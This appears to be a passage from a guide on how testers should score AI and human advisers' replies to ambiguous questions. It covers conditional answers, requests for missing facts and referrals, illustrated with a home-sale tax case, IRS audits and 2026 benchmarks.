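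When two of the things in the passage could fly, a plain answer had to mention both to count as correct, but a hedge only had to mention one. So "The owl can fly because it has wings" counted as wrong, while "If you mean the owl, it can fly because it has wings" counted as correct. This is partly reasonable, because the conditional version shows the user that "it" was unclear. But Ellinger and Groh checked which things a reply mentioned, not whether its explanation was true, so a conditional answer could count as correct and still misinform the user.

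In AbstentionBench, a reply that answers every possible reading of an ambiguous question can count as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues told the model that labeled the replies to ignore accuracy when deciding whether a reply abstained. They also left out a set of questions whose answers depend on the date, because these have several answers rather than none. The home seller's short question could also be said to have several answers.

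*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) has no category for conditional answers. Su and Cardie recorded whether replies to 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Typically over 95% contained an answer, and they conclude that models almost always commit to an answer instead of expressing the ambiguity. The results clearly show that the ten models, all now old, asked very few clarifying questions. They are weaker evidence that the models didn't express the ambiguity, because the categories don't separate replies that guess at one reading from replies that answer every reading.

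Two other schemes score replies on their content. Sadi and colleagues score any reply that commits to one or more candidate answers on what it claims, but their stated rule doesn't specify how to score a reply with one right candidate and one wrong one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes instructions for a model judge that scores a reply under one reading of the question at a time, so the score focuses on what a particular user needed. But the judge must also check for irrelevant information, so a reply could lose marks for correct branches that this user didn't need.

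| Scheme | How it treats a conditional answer | Effect of a false branch |
|---|---|---|
| Ellinger and Groh | Hedge | None, if the reply mentions a possible referent |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Can be an abstention if the question is ambiguous | None on the label |
| Su and Cardie | Answer | None on the label |
| Sadi and colleagues | Answer, scored on content | Can make the reply wrong |
| *Rational Clarification* | Scored from 0 to 10 for one reading | Lowers the score if it is the branch for that reading |

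If a model replaced its guesses with accurate conditional answers, it would appear to hedge more under Ellinger and Groh's scheme and to abstain more in AbstentionBench. Su and Cardie's categories would show no change.

Testers can also suppress conditional answers by accident. In Ellinger and Groh's experiment, GPT-4o replied correctly to 81% of the ambiguous English questions, but only 18% when the prompt asked for simple language. When the prompt told the model to try to resolve the ambiguity and then either ask for clarification or answer, it replied correctly to 44%, and hedges (which include conditional answers) almost disappeared. GPT-4o is an old model, but a tester who adds "keep it simple" to a planted question may still be testing the effect of those words.

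### What "if" commits an adviser to

Suppose the adviser tells the home seller, "If you lived there for less than a year, you can't exclude anything." This is bad advice, because someone with a qualifying job move can still use a partial exclusion. But she lived there for exactly 12 months, so the condition doesn't apply to her. Is the statement false?

In textbook logic, the material conditional "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. A tester who scored the branches of a conditional answer this way would never penalize bad advice for a case other than the planted user's.

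Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, argues that this is the wrong account of ordinary "if". She holds that to assert "if P, Q" is to assert Q under the supposition that P. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), describes a related proposal by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who gave a conditional no truth value when P is false.

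| Is P true? | Is Q true? | Material conditional | De Finetti's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | No | False | False |
| No | Yes or no | True | No truth value |

Edgington illustrates the difference by asking how likely it is that if a fair die lands on an even number, it lands on six. Most people would consider only the three even numbers and answer 1/3. The material conditional gives 2/3, because it is also true whenever the die lands on 1, 3 or 5.

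The same thing can happen to an error rate. If $P(A)$ is the share of users who meet a branch's condition and $P(B \mid A)$ is the share of those users for whom its advice is right, then the material conditional is true for this share of all users:

$$P(\text{not } A) + P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

If 100 people with qualifying job moves ask about their home sales, and 10 of them lived in their homes for less than a year, the adviser's branch is wrong for all 10. Scored as a material conditional, it is true for the other 90, so it looks 90% accurate. If only two people had lived in their homes for less than a year, it would look 98% accurate, so the same bad advice scores higher when fewer people meet its condition. On Edgington's view, only the people who meet the condition matter, and the branch is right for none of them.

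Defenders of the material conditional include the philosopher H. P. Grice, who argued that its odd results are true but misleading to say. Edgington replies that the problem affects beliefs as well as statements. Someone who thinks a party will probably lose an election can reasonably reject "If it wins, it will dismantle the health service." On the material reading, that person is inconsistent, because the conditional is true if the party loses.

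Testers don't need to settle this dispute. Timothy Williamson, a recent defender of the material conditional, accepts that people normally judge a conditional by supposing its first part and asking what follows. Testers should score the adviser's branches this way because the seller will read them this way.

### Checking a branch that doesn't apply to the user

Under de Finetti's account, the planted user can't show that a branch is false unless she meets its condition, but testers can still check it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", and nobody touches it. An electrician could still find out whether the wire is live. To let testers check advice in a similar way, the answer key should contain the rules for each likely case, including cases that don't apply to the planted user.

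A natural method is to change the planted user's facts just enough to meet the condition. This resembles Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, which considers the possible situation closest to the real one. But the closest situation can be unusual. The encyclopedia gives the example of 100 straws, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. If you pick one at random, how likely is it that if it's over 10 cm, it's under 15 cm? The sensible answer is 10%, because only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm. Stalnaker's theory appears to give 91%, because the closest alternative to a 10 cm straw is the 11 cm one.

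A tester who checks a conditional answer against only one person could mark bad advice as correct. For example, "If your gain is over the limit, you'll owe tax on only a few dollars" is true of a seller who is $10 over the limit but not of most sellers who exceed it. It is better to try each branch of the answer on several typical people.

Some branches are right for only some of the people they cover. "If your new job is at least 50 miles farther away, you owe nothing" is right for the home seller but wrong for someone with the same history and a $200,000 gain. On one view, denying "if A, then C" means "A and not C". On another, it means "if A, then not C". In *On the negation of indicative conditionals*, Egré and Politzer argue for a weaker meaning, "if A, possibly not C", from which listeners can get the stronger ones in context. On their view, one realistic exception is enough to deny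 the branch. This is the safer standard for advice, but testers should label such a branch "too broad" to distinguish it from one that is wrong for everyone it covers.

The key should also record what evidence the adviser had. Williamson imagines a nuclear plant where several warning lights are connected to one detector. If the detector works, every light is red when the core overheats and green when it doesn't. If it is broken, each light is red or green at random. An engineer who sees only a red light concludes that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. Another, who sees only a green light, concludes that if the detector is working, the core is not overheating. Both have reasoned correctly, and their reports together show that the detector is broken. Two technicians who contradict each other might likewise have reasoned correctly from different symptoms, but two advisers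 who contradict each other about a settled tax rule don't have this excuse.

### Five checks on the home sale question

Testers can score a conditional answer in five steps:

1. List the branches, including any introduced by "unless" or "otherwise".
2. Mark each branch true, false or too broad.
3. Check whether any branch covers the planted user.
4. Check whether she could tell which branch is hers.
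5. Check whether a likely branch is missing.

Here is a sound reply to the inspectors' short question:

"If your new job is at least 50 miles farther from the house than your old one was, you can exclude gain up to a limit, which is $125,000 for a single owner who lived there for 12 months. If the job is closer than that, you'd have to show that work was your main reason for selling. If you can't, and had no other qualifying reason, the whole gain is taxable."

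The reply would have a false branch if the adviser added, "But if you lived there for less than a year, you can't exclude anything."

This reply leaves out the user's case:

"If you owned the house and lived in it for at least two of the last five years, you can exclude up to $250,000 of gain. If you had to sell early because of your health, a smaller limit applies."

| Check | Sound reply | Reply with a false branch | Reply that omits her case |
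|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | Distant job, nearer job with proof, nearer job without proof | The same, plus less than a year in the house | Two years in the house, health problem |
| Are they true? | Yes | All but the last | Yes |
| Is she covered? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can she find her branch? | Yes | Yes | There isn't one |
| Is a likely branch missing? | No | No | Yes, job moves |
| Verdict | Correct | Correct, with a false branch recorded | Confident error |

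The sound reply leaves out the rule for people who recently used the exclusion on another home. That rule would lower the limit only for people who sold the old home after buying the new one, because someone who sold the old home first has gone at least as long since that sale as she has owned the new one. A note about the rule would be useful, but the reply can be correct without it.

Scoring the last reply as a confident error is harsher, since every sentence in it is true. But the seller has already said she bought the house last year and moved for work. She will see that neither branch fits her and probably conclude that she owes tax. True conditionals can easily mislead this way. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a match is certain to be cancelled because all the players have flu, and someone says only, "If it rains, the match will be cancelled." Listeners will assume it might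 go ahead in dry weather. If the adviser had added "Job moves have their own rule, which I haven't covered", the seller would have known what to look up, and the reply would have been scored as incomplete instead.

The fourth check catches conditions that users can't apply. "If you meet the requirements for a partial exclusion, you can use one" is true but unhelpful. "If your new job is more than 50 miles away, you qualify" is worse, because it leaves out the distance to the old job. The Philadelphia owner, whose temporary workplace was 72 miles from her house, would confidently but wrongly conclude that she qualifies.

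For the last check, testers shouldn't require every branch. The ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's sample had an average of 4.3 readings each, and a reply that covered them all could be tiresome to read. Ellinger and Groh keep a stricter category for replies that mention every suitable referent and nothing irrelevant. Only 37% of GPT-4o's replies to the ambiguous English questions met that standard, while 81% counted as correct. For advice, it is reasonable to require the branches that a substantial number of people asking the question would need, plus any rare ones where a mistake would have serious consequences.

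### Stated assumptions

A stated assumption works like the condition in a one-branch conditional answer, as long as the seller can check it. If the assumption is false for her, she can see that the answer doesn't apply to her, so the reply is incomplete but not a confident error.

The assumption also has to be visible before she acts. If a long reply opens with "You owe nothing" and states the assumption only at the end, that statement should meet the same standard as a late correction and make clear that her own answer might change.

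"Since your new job is over 50 miles farther away, you owe nothing" is a borderline case. The adviser asserts something the seller never said. But the seller knows where she works, so she can spot a mistake as easily as if the adviser had said "assuming". It seems fair to treat the two wordings alike when the user knows the fact better than the adviser.

Models rarely stated assumptions in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, who put the rate at 5.7%. The researchers searched for particular strings of text, which could miss unusual wording. They also counted answers that only noted something was missing, so the share that named a specific assumption may be even lower. A tester who gives credit for stated assumptions would therefore excuse few of the wrong answers in that experiment.

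### When a false branch is a confident error

Testers should judge a false branch of a conditional answer like any other false advice if the planted user would follow it. For example, if she had lived in her house for three months, "If you lived there for less than a year, you can't exclude anything" would be as bad as a flat "You can't exclude anything." The same applies if a badly worded condition leads her to follow a false branch that wasn't meant for her.

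It is harder to decide whether to count a false branch that she wouldn't follow. Some other people who ask the same question would follow it, which is a reason to count it, but doing so penalizes thorough advisers. Suppose each branch has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. A reply with five branches then has a 23% chance of containing at least one false branch ($1 - 0.95^5$), although any one user still has only a 5% chance of following a false one. An adviser who guessed a single branch and left out the rest could look more accurate.

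It is better not to count a false branch of a conditional answer as a confident error, and to report separately how many conditional answers contain one.

Conditions that are up to the user are an exception. The philosopher David Lewis imagined telling someone, "You won't eat those and live", about some perfectly good mushrooms. The listener leaves them alone, so the statement turns out to be true. An adviser could mislead the home seller in the same way by saying, "If you claim the exclusion, the IRS will fine you." She believes it, doesn't claim the exclusion, and pays tax she doesn't owe. The condition is never met, but only because she followed the advice. Testers should count this as a confident error, since the advice was about a choice she faced.

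## Requests for missing facts

Asking for a fact is the correct reply when the user hasn't given it, it could change the advice, she can supply it, and a wrong guess would harm her more than the delay would. The earlier table of verdicts dealt only with the first two of these conditions. The other two matter because an adviser can be right not to ask about a deciding fact, for instance if the user can't find it out.

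### What a question is worth

Decision theorists compare asking with guessing by working out the value of information, which is how much better off someone can expect to be after learning a fact. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that have to choose between asking and acting. If $EU(a)$ is the expected benefit of advice $a$, then a question with possible answers $y$ and cost $c$ has a net value of

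$$\mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a EU(a \mid y)\right] - \max_a EU(a) - c$$

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and stops asking when no question has a positive one.

Suppose an adviser knows everything about a home seller except how far away her new job is. Of the sellers in her position, 80% moved far enough to owe nothing and 20% owe $6,000 (all figures are invented). If the adviser wrongly says she owes the money, she overpays by $6,000. If the adviser wrongly says she owes nothing, she pays late, with $1,500 in penalties and interest.

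| Reply | Chance of being wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you owe tax" | 80% | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| "No, you don't" | 20% | $1,500 | $300 |
| Ask about the distance, then answer | 0% | – | $2 of her time |

The best guess is "no", and asking saves her $298 compared with that guess. When one fact settles the matter, as it does here, the formula becomes

$$\text{net value} = s \times p \times L - c$$

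where $s$ is the chance that the user can supply the fact, $p$ is the chance that the best guess is wrong, and $L$ is the loss if it is. All four conditions are in this formula. If she has already given the fact, or it can't change the advice, $p$ is zero. If she can't supply it, $s$ is zero. The question then has a cost and no benefit.

With these figures, asking is worthwhile if at least about 1 in 750 sellers moved too short a distance. But if a wrong "no" cost only $5, the question would save $1 on average and take $2 worth of her time. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide whether to ask in much the same way, by considering how much they could lose if they acted on what they know now.

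In tax or law, a wrong guess usually does far more harm than a minute of questions, so testers don't need to put a dollar figure on every question. The fourth condition mainly matters when the decision is trivial or the delay is dangerous. Whether a question meets the third condition depends partly on its wording. Few home sellers could answer "What was your adjusted basis?", but most could say what they paid for the house and spent on improvements.

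### The 19-year-old dependent

TIGTA's 2005 report describes how IRS staff were supposed to answer a parent who asked, "Can I claim my 19-year-old child as a dependent?" Their guide's section on dependents had 14 pages and 37 questions. In TIGTA's summary, the employee first asked whether the child had a valid Social Security number and what the parent's income was, because the exemption shrank at high incomes. The child then had to meet five tests. These rules applied to 2004 returns and have since changed.

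| Test | What the employee asked | When the question was idle |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | How the two were related and, if the child wasn't a qualifying relative, how long the child had lived in the home | The parent had said "my son" or "my daughter" |
| Citizenship | Whether the child was a US citizen or resident alien | The parent had already said so |
| Joint return | Whether the child was single or married | The child had already failed another test |
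| Income | How much the child earned | The child was a full-time student |
| Support | How much of the child's support the parent paid | The child had already failed another test |

A question is idle if no answer could change the advice. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a question has no positive information value if the answer changes neither what the agent believes nor how good its options are. Asking "Does she live with you?" to find out whether a son or daughter is a dependent was idle, even though it sounds relevant, because the relationship alone met the first test.

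TIGTA's summary leaves out student status, which mattered for a 19-year-old because the income limit didn't apply to full-time students under 24. So the employee needed to ask whether the child was a student before asking about the child's income.

Because the child had to meet all five tests, an employee needed much less information to say "no" than to say "yes". Learning that the child was neither a citizen nor a resident was enough for a "no", but an employee who said "yes" after checking only four tests was still guessing about the fifth. Testers therefore can't judge whether an adviser asked enough questions by counting them.

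Staff answered 17 of 21 questions on this topic correctly in 2005. Across all topics, they were right 78% of the time when they used the guide or other required tools and 36% when they didn't. They complained that the guide was cumbersome and made them look less credible. Asking also seemed to take time. Accuracy was 86% on the 21 questions where staff spent longest, an average of 41 minutes each, and 63% on the rest, which took 14 minutes on average. An extra half hour is still worth spending to avoid a wrong tax return.

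### Bad requests

An adviser can ask for the wrong facts, or ask for the right ones and then do nothing useful with them.

| Fault | Example with the home seller | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for what she already gave | She says her employer transferred her, and the adviser asks why she sold | Needless request |
| Asks about an irrelevant fact | "Will you use the money to buy another home?" | Needless request |
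| Asks for too few facts, then advises | The adviser asks only about her gain and says, "You owe nothing" | Unsupported guess, and also a confident error if false |
| Asks, then never answers | She supplies every fact, and the adviser says that home sales are complicated | Non-answer |

Some models habitually ask for more facts, even when they have all the available evidence. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic medical cases. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. With all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for another fact in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Half is a high rate, even though the models weren't told that the record was complete and a doctor might have found something else worth asking.

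Irrelevant questions are worse when they crowd out important ones. The scoring rules in *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, deduct one point for a few unnecessary questions about personal safety in a case that isn't an emergency, and at least three points if such questions dominate and delay critical ones, such as whether anyone signed a contract.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) treats irrelevant requests more generously when training a model. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and 1.0 if it also correctly identifies what is missing. Partial credit makes sense in training because an irrelevant request is still better than an invented answer. In a test for confident false advice, an irrelevant request shouldn't count as either an error or a correct reply.

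An adviser can also obtain a fact and then ignore it. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, tested AI agents on a question from an investor living outside India who asked how much she would receive from selling a fund. The fund company would withhold tax because she was a non-resident. In one set of 15 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up her residency every time, but in 14 of them it repeated a calculation tool's figure for a resident, which overstated her payment by about 16,500 rupees. The researchers had picked this model because it failed in earlier trials, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash made no such mistakes in 20 runs.

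The agent took the fact from a stored profile, but an adviser who asks the user for it can make the same mistake. The resulting advice is a confident error, and it is probably more persuasive than a plain guess because the user will assume the adviser took her answer into account.

### Five chatbots, a mortgage and travel insurance

In 2026 Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot and Perplexity. One question was how much the user could borrow for a mortgage. If a chatbot asked for details, the researchers said the user was employed, earned £35,000 and had saved £10,000 for a deposit. All five asked about salary. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity also asked about the deposit, but Gemini and AI Overviews didn't in their first replies.

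Whether the deposit is a deciding fact depends on the lender. Suppose a lender offers up to 4.5 times salary, £157,500 here, and up to 95% of the home's price. A £10,000 deposit is enough for a loan of £190,000, so the salary sets the limit. If the lender stops at 90%, the same deposit supports a loan of only £90,000. A chatbot given only the salary would still say £157,500, so it should ask about the deposit or make the figure conditional on it.

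The researchers also asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, without saying they were in the UK. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave information that didn't apply there. ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, whereas UK insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A British traveler who had heart treatment a year ago could decide not to declare it and then have a claim refused. Such a reply is a confident error unless it made clear that it described another country's insurance.

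ChatGPT and Perplexity asked for the salary and deposit in the mortgage question but not for the country in the insurance question, perhaps because people expect to be asked for those facts when they discuss mortgages, while a question about insurance looks complete without a country. One question of each kind is too few to rank the chatbots. Asking good questions also didn't go with higher overall accuracy. Gemini scored highest across the 15 questions (67%), and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest (58%).

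### A script for the rest of the conversation

A test that ends after one reply can score only whether the adviser asked for missing facts and whether those facts would decide the answer. The 33.7% clarification rate in the experiment with full and reduced questions is a score of this kind, so it doesn't show whether the models would have given good advice once they had the facts.

To find that out, testers have to continue the conversation, and they need a script of facts that the user reveals only when asked. Here is one for the home seller:

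| What the adviser asks about | What the user reveals |
|---|---|
| Her gain | $40,000, after selling costs and improvements |
| Ownership and residence | She bought the house and moved in during January 2024, and sold it exactly 12 months later |
| Distance to work | The old office was 10 miles from the house and the new one is 210 |
| Earlier home sales | She has never used the exclusion |
| Her situation in general | Nothing yet; she asks what the adviser needs to know |
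| Anything else | She isn't sure |

If an adviser asks about a deciding fact that isn't in the script, the script is at fault. Testers should add the fact and run the question again.

*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of script. The model being tested reads an account of a hospital incident and decides whether Minnesota law requires the hospital to report it to the state. It can put questions to a second model, which has the full facts and either answers, rejects the question as too vague, or replies that the fact is unknown. After ten turns, the tested model has to give a verdict.

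The rule about vague questions matters because a helpful user may supply facts the adviser didn't ask for. If an adviser says, "Tell me about your finances", and the user lists her salary, deposit and debts, the adviser gets credit for knowing what to ask. The same happens if it asks only about salary and the user adds the deposit. Which? doesn't say whether its researchers held back the deposit from chatbots that asked only about salary, so the test shows which facts the chatbots requested but not how well they would have managed without the others. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a simulated user that reveals only what the model explicitly asks for, and a checklist to record which missing facts the model obtained.

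Real users don't always answer so neatly. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 461 legal cases with four kinds of simulated client: cooperative, dependent, withdrawn and adversarial. The facts of each case stayed the same, but the clients differed in how much they volunteered. Models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients, who arguably need the most guidance. A test with only cooperative simulated users will therefore make advisers look better than they are.

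At the end of the conversation, testers should record whether the adviser asked when it needed to, whether it asked for the facts that decide the answer, and whether its final advice was correct.

### Benchmarks in medicine, law and finance

Several benchmarks from 2026, including the two just described, report these results separately. Two others are LexPilot, in which Zhang and colleagues pair a complete and an incomplete version of each legal consultation, and *FinInteract*, in which Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) test models on questions about company accounts. The F1 scores in the table combine how often a model's requests were justified with how often it asked when it should have, and a perfect score is 100. LexPilot averages this score with the equivalent one for complete consultations.

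| Benchmark | Design | Asking | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSEBench (medicine), Han and colleagues | 1,362 cases without a deciding fact and 3,712 others; up to 10 turns | Gemini 3.1 Pro: F1 of 88 for when to ask, 77 for asking about the right facts | 92% correct on cases without a deciding fact |
| LexPilot (Chinese law), Zhang and colleagues | 432 incomplete consultations and 432 complete ones; up to two rounds of questions | Claude Opus 5: averaged F1 of 72 for when to ask; a useful question in 74% of incomplete cases | Verdict predictions on average 24% worse than with complete facts |
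| DLawBench (Chinese and US law), Zhang and colleagues | 461 cases; up to 10 turns | GPT-5.5: 58% on the inquiries that experts specified | 56% on legal analysis |
| FinInteract (finance), Wang and colleagues | 173 ambiguous questions; the user answers only yes, no or "I don't know" | GPT-5 asked on 99% of questions | 20% correct, against 95% when given the missing information |

The scores aren't comparable across rows. PSEBench and LexPilot include cases where asking is unnecessary, so a model that always asks loses marks. Every case in DLawBench and FinInteract requires a question, so they can detect needless asking only through the limit on turns.

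FinInteract shows by far the largest gap between how often a model asks and how often it answers correctly. GPT-5 nearly always asked, and its questions were usually about the right kind of ambiguity, but only a fifth of its final answers were correct. Forcing it to ask four questions lowered its accuracy to 1.5%. The yes-or-no format may explain some of this, since people given 50 of the questions under the same rules got only 30% right. Some of the answer keys are also debatable. For "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?", the correct answer in the key is the company total of $46.75 billion, and one division's $62.87 billion is listed as the reading a non-expert would assume, although most people would surely mean the company.

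Yang and Wu's medical experiment shows a smaller version of the same gap. They compared Qwen's diagnoses when it chose which fact to learn with those when it received a random one. Qwen gave a diagnosis more often after choosing (68% of cases against 57%), but its correct diagnoses rose only from 38% to 44%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Specialist training doesn't reliably help models notice or ask for missing facts. *MedClarify* (2026) found that missing information raised diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 percentage points, yet the three medical models in PSEBench asked no questions in at least 98.8% of the cases that lacked a deciding fact. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed essential premises from finance exam questions and found that most finance models couldn't clearly identify what was missing. LegalOne-8B, a small legal model, was better than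 five larger general models at spotting incomplete consultations in LexPilot, but it came last of 26 models in DLawBench's full interviews.

### Right answers without the questions

If an adviser tells the home seller "no" without asking her anything, the reply is scored as an unsupported guess, neither correct nor an error. One argument for scoring it as correct is that her return is accurate, and another is that skipping questions can be good judgment. If an experienced adviser knows that only one caller in a thousand has moved too short a distance, asking everyone about it may not be worth the time. Scoring advisers on the questions they ask also rewards staff for reading out all 37 questions. Such a rule is partly why the IRS's stricter standard lowered its 2005 accuracy figure to 39%.

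The argument against this is that a guess between two possible answers will often be right. PSEBench withholds facts needed to decide between the two verdicts, so a model that doesn't ask can't know the answer. The last column of the next table gives the minimum share of cases that each model got right without asking anything. For example, GPT-5 asked nothing in 26.2% of cases but was wrong in only 11.3%, so it was right without asking in at least 14.9%.

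| Model | Asked nothing | Correct verdict | Correct without asking (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 92.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 91.9% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 88.7% | 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (70B) | 98.8% | 42.2% | 41.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B mostly failed to detect that anything was missing, and most of its correct verdicts were luck. If these correct guesses count as right, it looks like a mediocre adviser that gets two thirds of cases right.

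An answer key can also reward guessing if it records only the most obvious reading of a question. When GPT-4o could search company filings but couldn't ask questions, 12.1% of its answers in FinInteract matched what the user meant. The same answers would have scored 37.0% against a key based on the reading a non-expert would assume.

The case against counting lucky answers as right is stronger. The answer key should list only the questions worth asking, so that an adviser who uses good judgment loses no points for skipping the rest.

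Testers can remove most of the luck by pairing planted users who ask the same question but whose facts call for opposite answers, and giving credit only when the adviser is right about both. An adviser that always says "no" then scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 25%. An adviser that asks for the missing facts and uses them can still score 100%.

### Asking or answering conditionally

When a conditional answer and a request for the missing fact would both be correct, which is more useful depends first on how many cases the answer must cover. Yadav and colleagues give the example of an Indian mutual fund that returned 14.72% a year to investors who bought directly and 13.97% to those who bought through a distributor. An adviser who doesn't know how the user bought the fund can easily give both figures. Yadav and colleagues recommend asking only when the adviser has no basis for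 an answer, and otherwise stating the basis and naming the alternatives that matter.

Whether a reply should ask for missing facts or give a conditional answer depends on the number of different outcomes, which can be much smaller than the number of combinations of facts. The five tests for a dependent could come out in 32 ways ($2^5$), but there were only two answers, so "yes, if all five of these are true" would have covered everyone. The home seller's tax depends on an amount of money, a number of months and a distance. A reply that covered the likely combinations would be long, and she might misapply it, so asking is better.

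Asking too many questions is a problem even when it prevents errors. Yadav and colleagues gave a small model a prompt that made it check whether its data matched the question. Its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but its questions to the user rose from 1 to 33 and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. When the data contained every alternative, clearly labeled, and no question was necessary, the model still asked one 21 times out of 53.

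When a question is urgent, it is usually better to give some advice before asking for missing facts. If a toddler has swallowed an unknown number of tablets, the adviser should tell the parent to call for emergency help before asking what the tablets were. Asking first would be correct for a tax question, but here it could cause serious harm, because the delay may do more harm than acting on incomplete information.

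A conditional answer is also safer if a follow-up would be slow or the user may not come back. In 2005, IRS staff could send questions they weren't trained to answer to specialists in writing, and the taxpayer was supposed to get a reply within 15 business days. A specialist who wrote back only to ask how much the child earned could have delayed the parent's answer by another three weeks, possibly past the filing deadline. A follow-up question takes seconds in a live chat, but some users will still leave after the first reply. An adviser can give the main branches and then ask for the fact that decides between them, so that a user who never replies still knows what her answer depends on.

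## Referral to a professional or an official source

If an adviser can't settle a question even after asking for the missing facts, the best reply may be to refer the user to someone who can. But advisers also say "see a professional" instead of answering an easy question, or at the end of a wrong answer. Testers therefore need to check what else the reply contains and whether this user needed a professional.

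### Four replies that mention a professional

In the first three examples, the home seller has given the adviser all her facts. In the last, another user has described crushing chest pain.

| Reply | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Referral instead of an answer | "I can't advise on taxes. Please speak to an accountant." | Needless referral |
| Referral added to a correct answer | "You owe nothing, because you moved for work and your gain is under your $125,000 limit. An accountant can help with the return if you'd like." | Correct |
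| Referral added to a false answer | "The full $40,000 is taxable. Consult a tax professional for personal advice." | Confident error |
| Urgent referral that is itself the correct advice | "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." | Correct |

The verdict on the false answer is the most debatable. An accountant who looked at her facts would probably find the partial exclusion, whichever step the adviser got wrong, whereas a hedge helps only if she looks up the right point herself. But the referral works only if she goes, and someone who has just heard a flat "taxable" has little reason to pay an accountant to repeat it. She may not even notice the referral, because "consult a tax professional" is such a common closing line.

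A wrong answer with a referral should count as a hedged error instead of a confident one only if the referral tells the user to have the answer checked before acting and explains why. "Have an accountant check this before you file, because a job transfer can change the result" meets that standard.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a case where timing matters even more. When someone asked how to vote in a Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Ending the answer with "see the state's website for details" wouldn't fix that mistake, because a voter who thinks she has another week has no reason to look today. Ending it with "Check the deadline on the state's website today, because mine may be out of date" probably would fix it.

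### Four conditions for an appropriate referral

A referral is appropriate when:

- the matter is beyond what the adviser can or may settle,
- the destination can settle it,
- the user can reach the destination in time, and
- the reply explains why she should go and how soon.

A chatbot can't listen to a patient's chest, and a clerk may not be allowed to answer certain questions. Neither limit applies to the home seller who has supplied all her facts, so referring her to an accountant fails the first condition.

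An official source doesn't automatically meet the second. Oliver left home to escape wildfire smoke, and if an adviser sends him to the IRS's publication on medical expenses, he will probably conclude that he can't deduct the trip. He needs someone who can tell him that the law is unsettled. Sending the home seller to a local IRS office also carries some risk. Staff at these offices gave 28 wrong answers in the latest test, though only four concerned the home sale. Twenty concerned how someone can get her share of a joint refund when her spouse owes back taxes.

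The third condition depends on the user's deadline and means. An accountant with no appointments until May can't help with a return due in April. The fourth is easy to overlook because "see a doctor" sounds complete, even though it could mean tonight or next month.

### The tax offices' scope rule

The IRS decides in advance which questions its local offices should answer. TIGTA defines an in-scope question as one that falls within the offices' services and the guidance tool that staff must use. Staff should answer in-scope questions and refer the rest. A reply such as "Call the tax-law line" can therefore be correct when the question is out of scope but a failure of service when it is in scope.

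This rule is useful to testers because they can mark each planted question as in or out of scope before they ask it. It also protects employees who admit that a question is beyond them. Other employees try to answer when they should fetch a colleague. IRS managers told TIGTA that one reason staff didn't use the required tool was that some tried to answer technical questions beyond their training.

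The weakness is that the organization under test sets the scope. If the IRS declared all home sales out of scope, every referral on the subject would count as correct, but the seller would be no better off. Testers should therefore publish the scope they used and report how many questions it excludes. If an employee cannot answer a question within the office's scope, referring the visitor elsewhere is a failure by the office but still better than guessing, so it should count as a needless referral and not as false advice.

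A general-purpose chatbot usually has no such list. If it routinely answers tax questions, it can't plausibly treat a tax question about an ordinary home sale as outside its role. A bank's chatbot can plausibly do so if the bank has restricted it to account questions.

### The 2026 audit of IRS offices

TIGTA's inspectors made 91 unannounced visits to IRS offices between February and May 2025, with these results:

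| Outcome | Visits |
|---|---|
| Full assistance, correct answer | 33 |
| Full assistance, incorrect answer | 28 |
| Brief reply, incomplete or inaccurate | 19 |
| Security guard refused entry | 9 |
| Office unexpectedly closed | 2 |

The 19 brief replies came from employees such as front-desk greeters, who didn't work through the tool's questions. In 17 of the 19 visits, the employee told the inspector to make an appointment. According to the scheduling records, a slot was free on arrival in 6 of those 17 cases and within an hour in the other 11.

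These referrals fail the first condition because the office was supposed to answer the question and could have done so that day. Many also left inspectors without a clear way to get help. Employees gave seven inspectors the appointment line's number, told six to call without giving them the number, and gave four no guidance on how to book.

Two greeters wrongly said that appointments were booked three to five weeks ahead. A visitor who believed them might give up on getting help and guess when filing. A false statement about where or when help is available should count as a confident error if it would change what the user does, even if it isn't tax advice.

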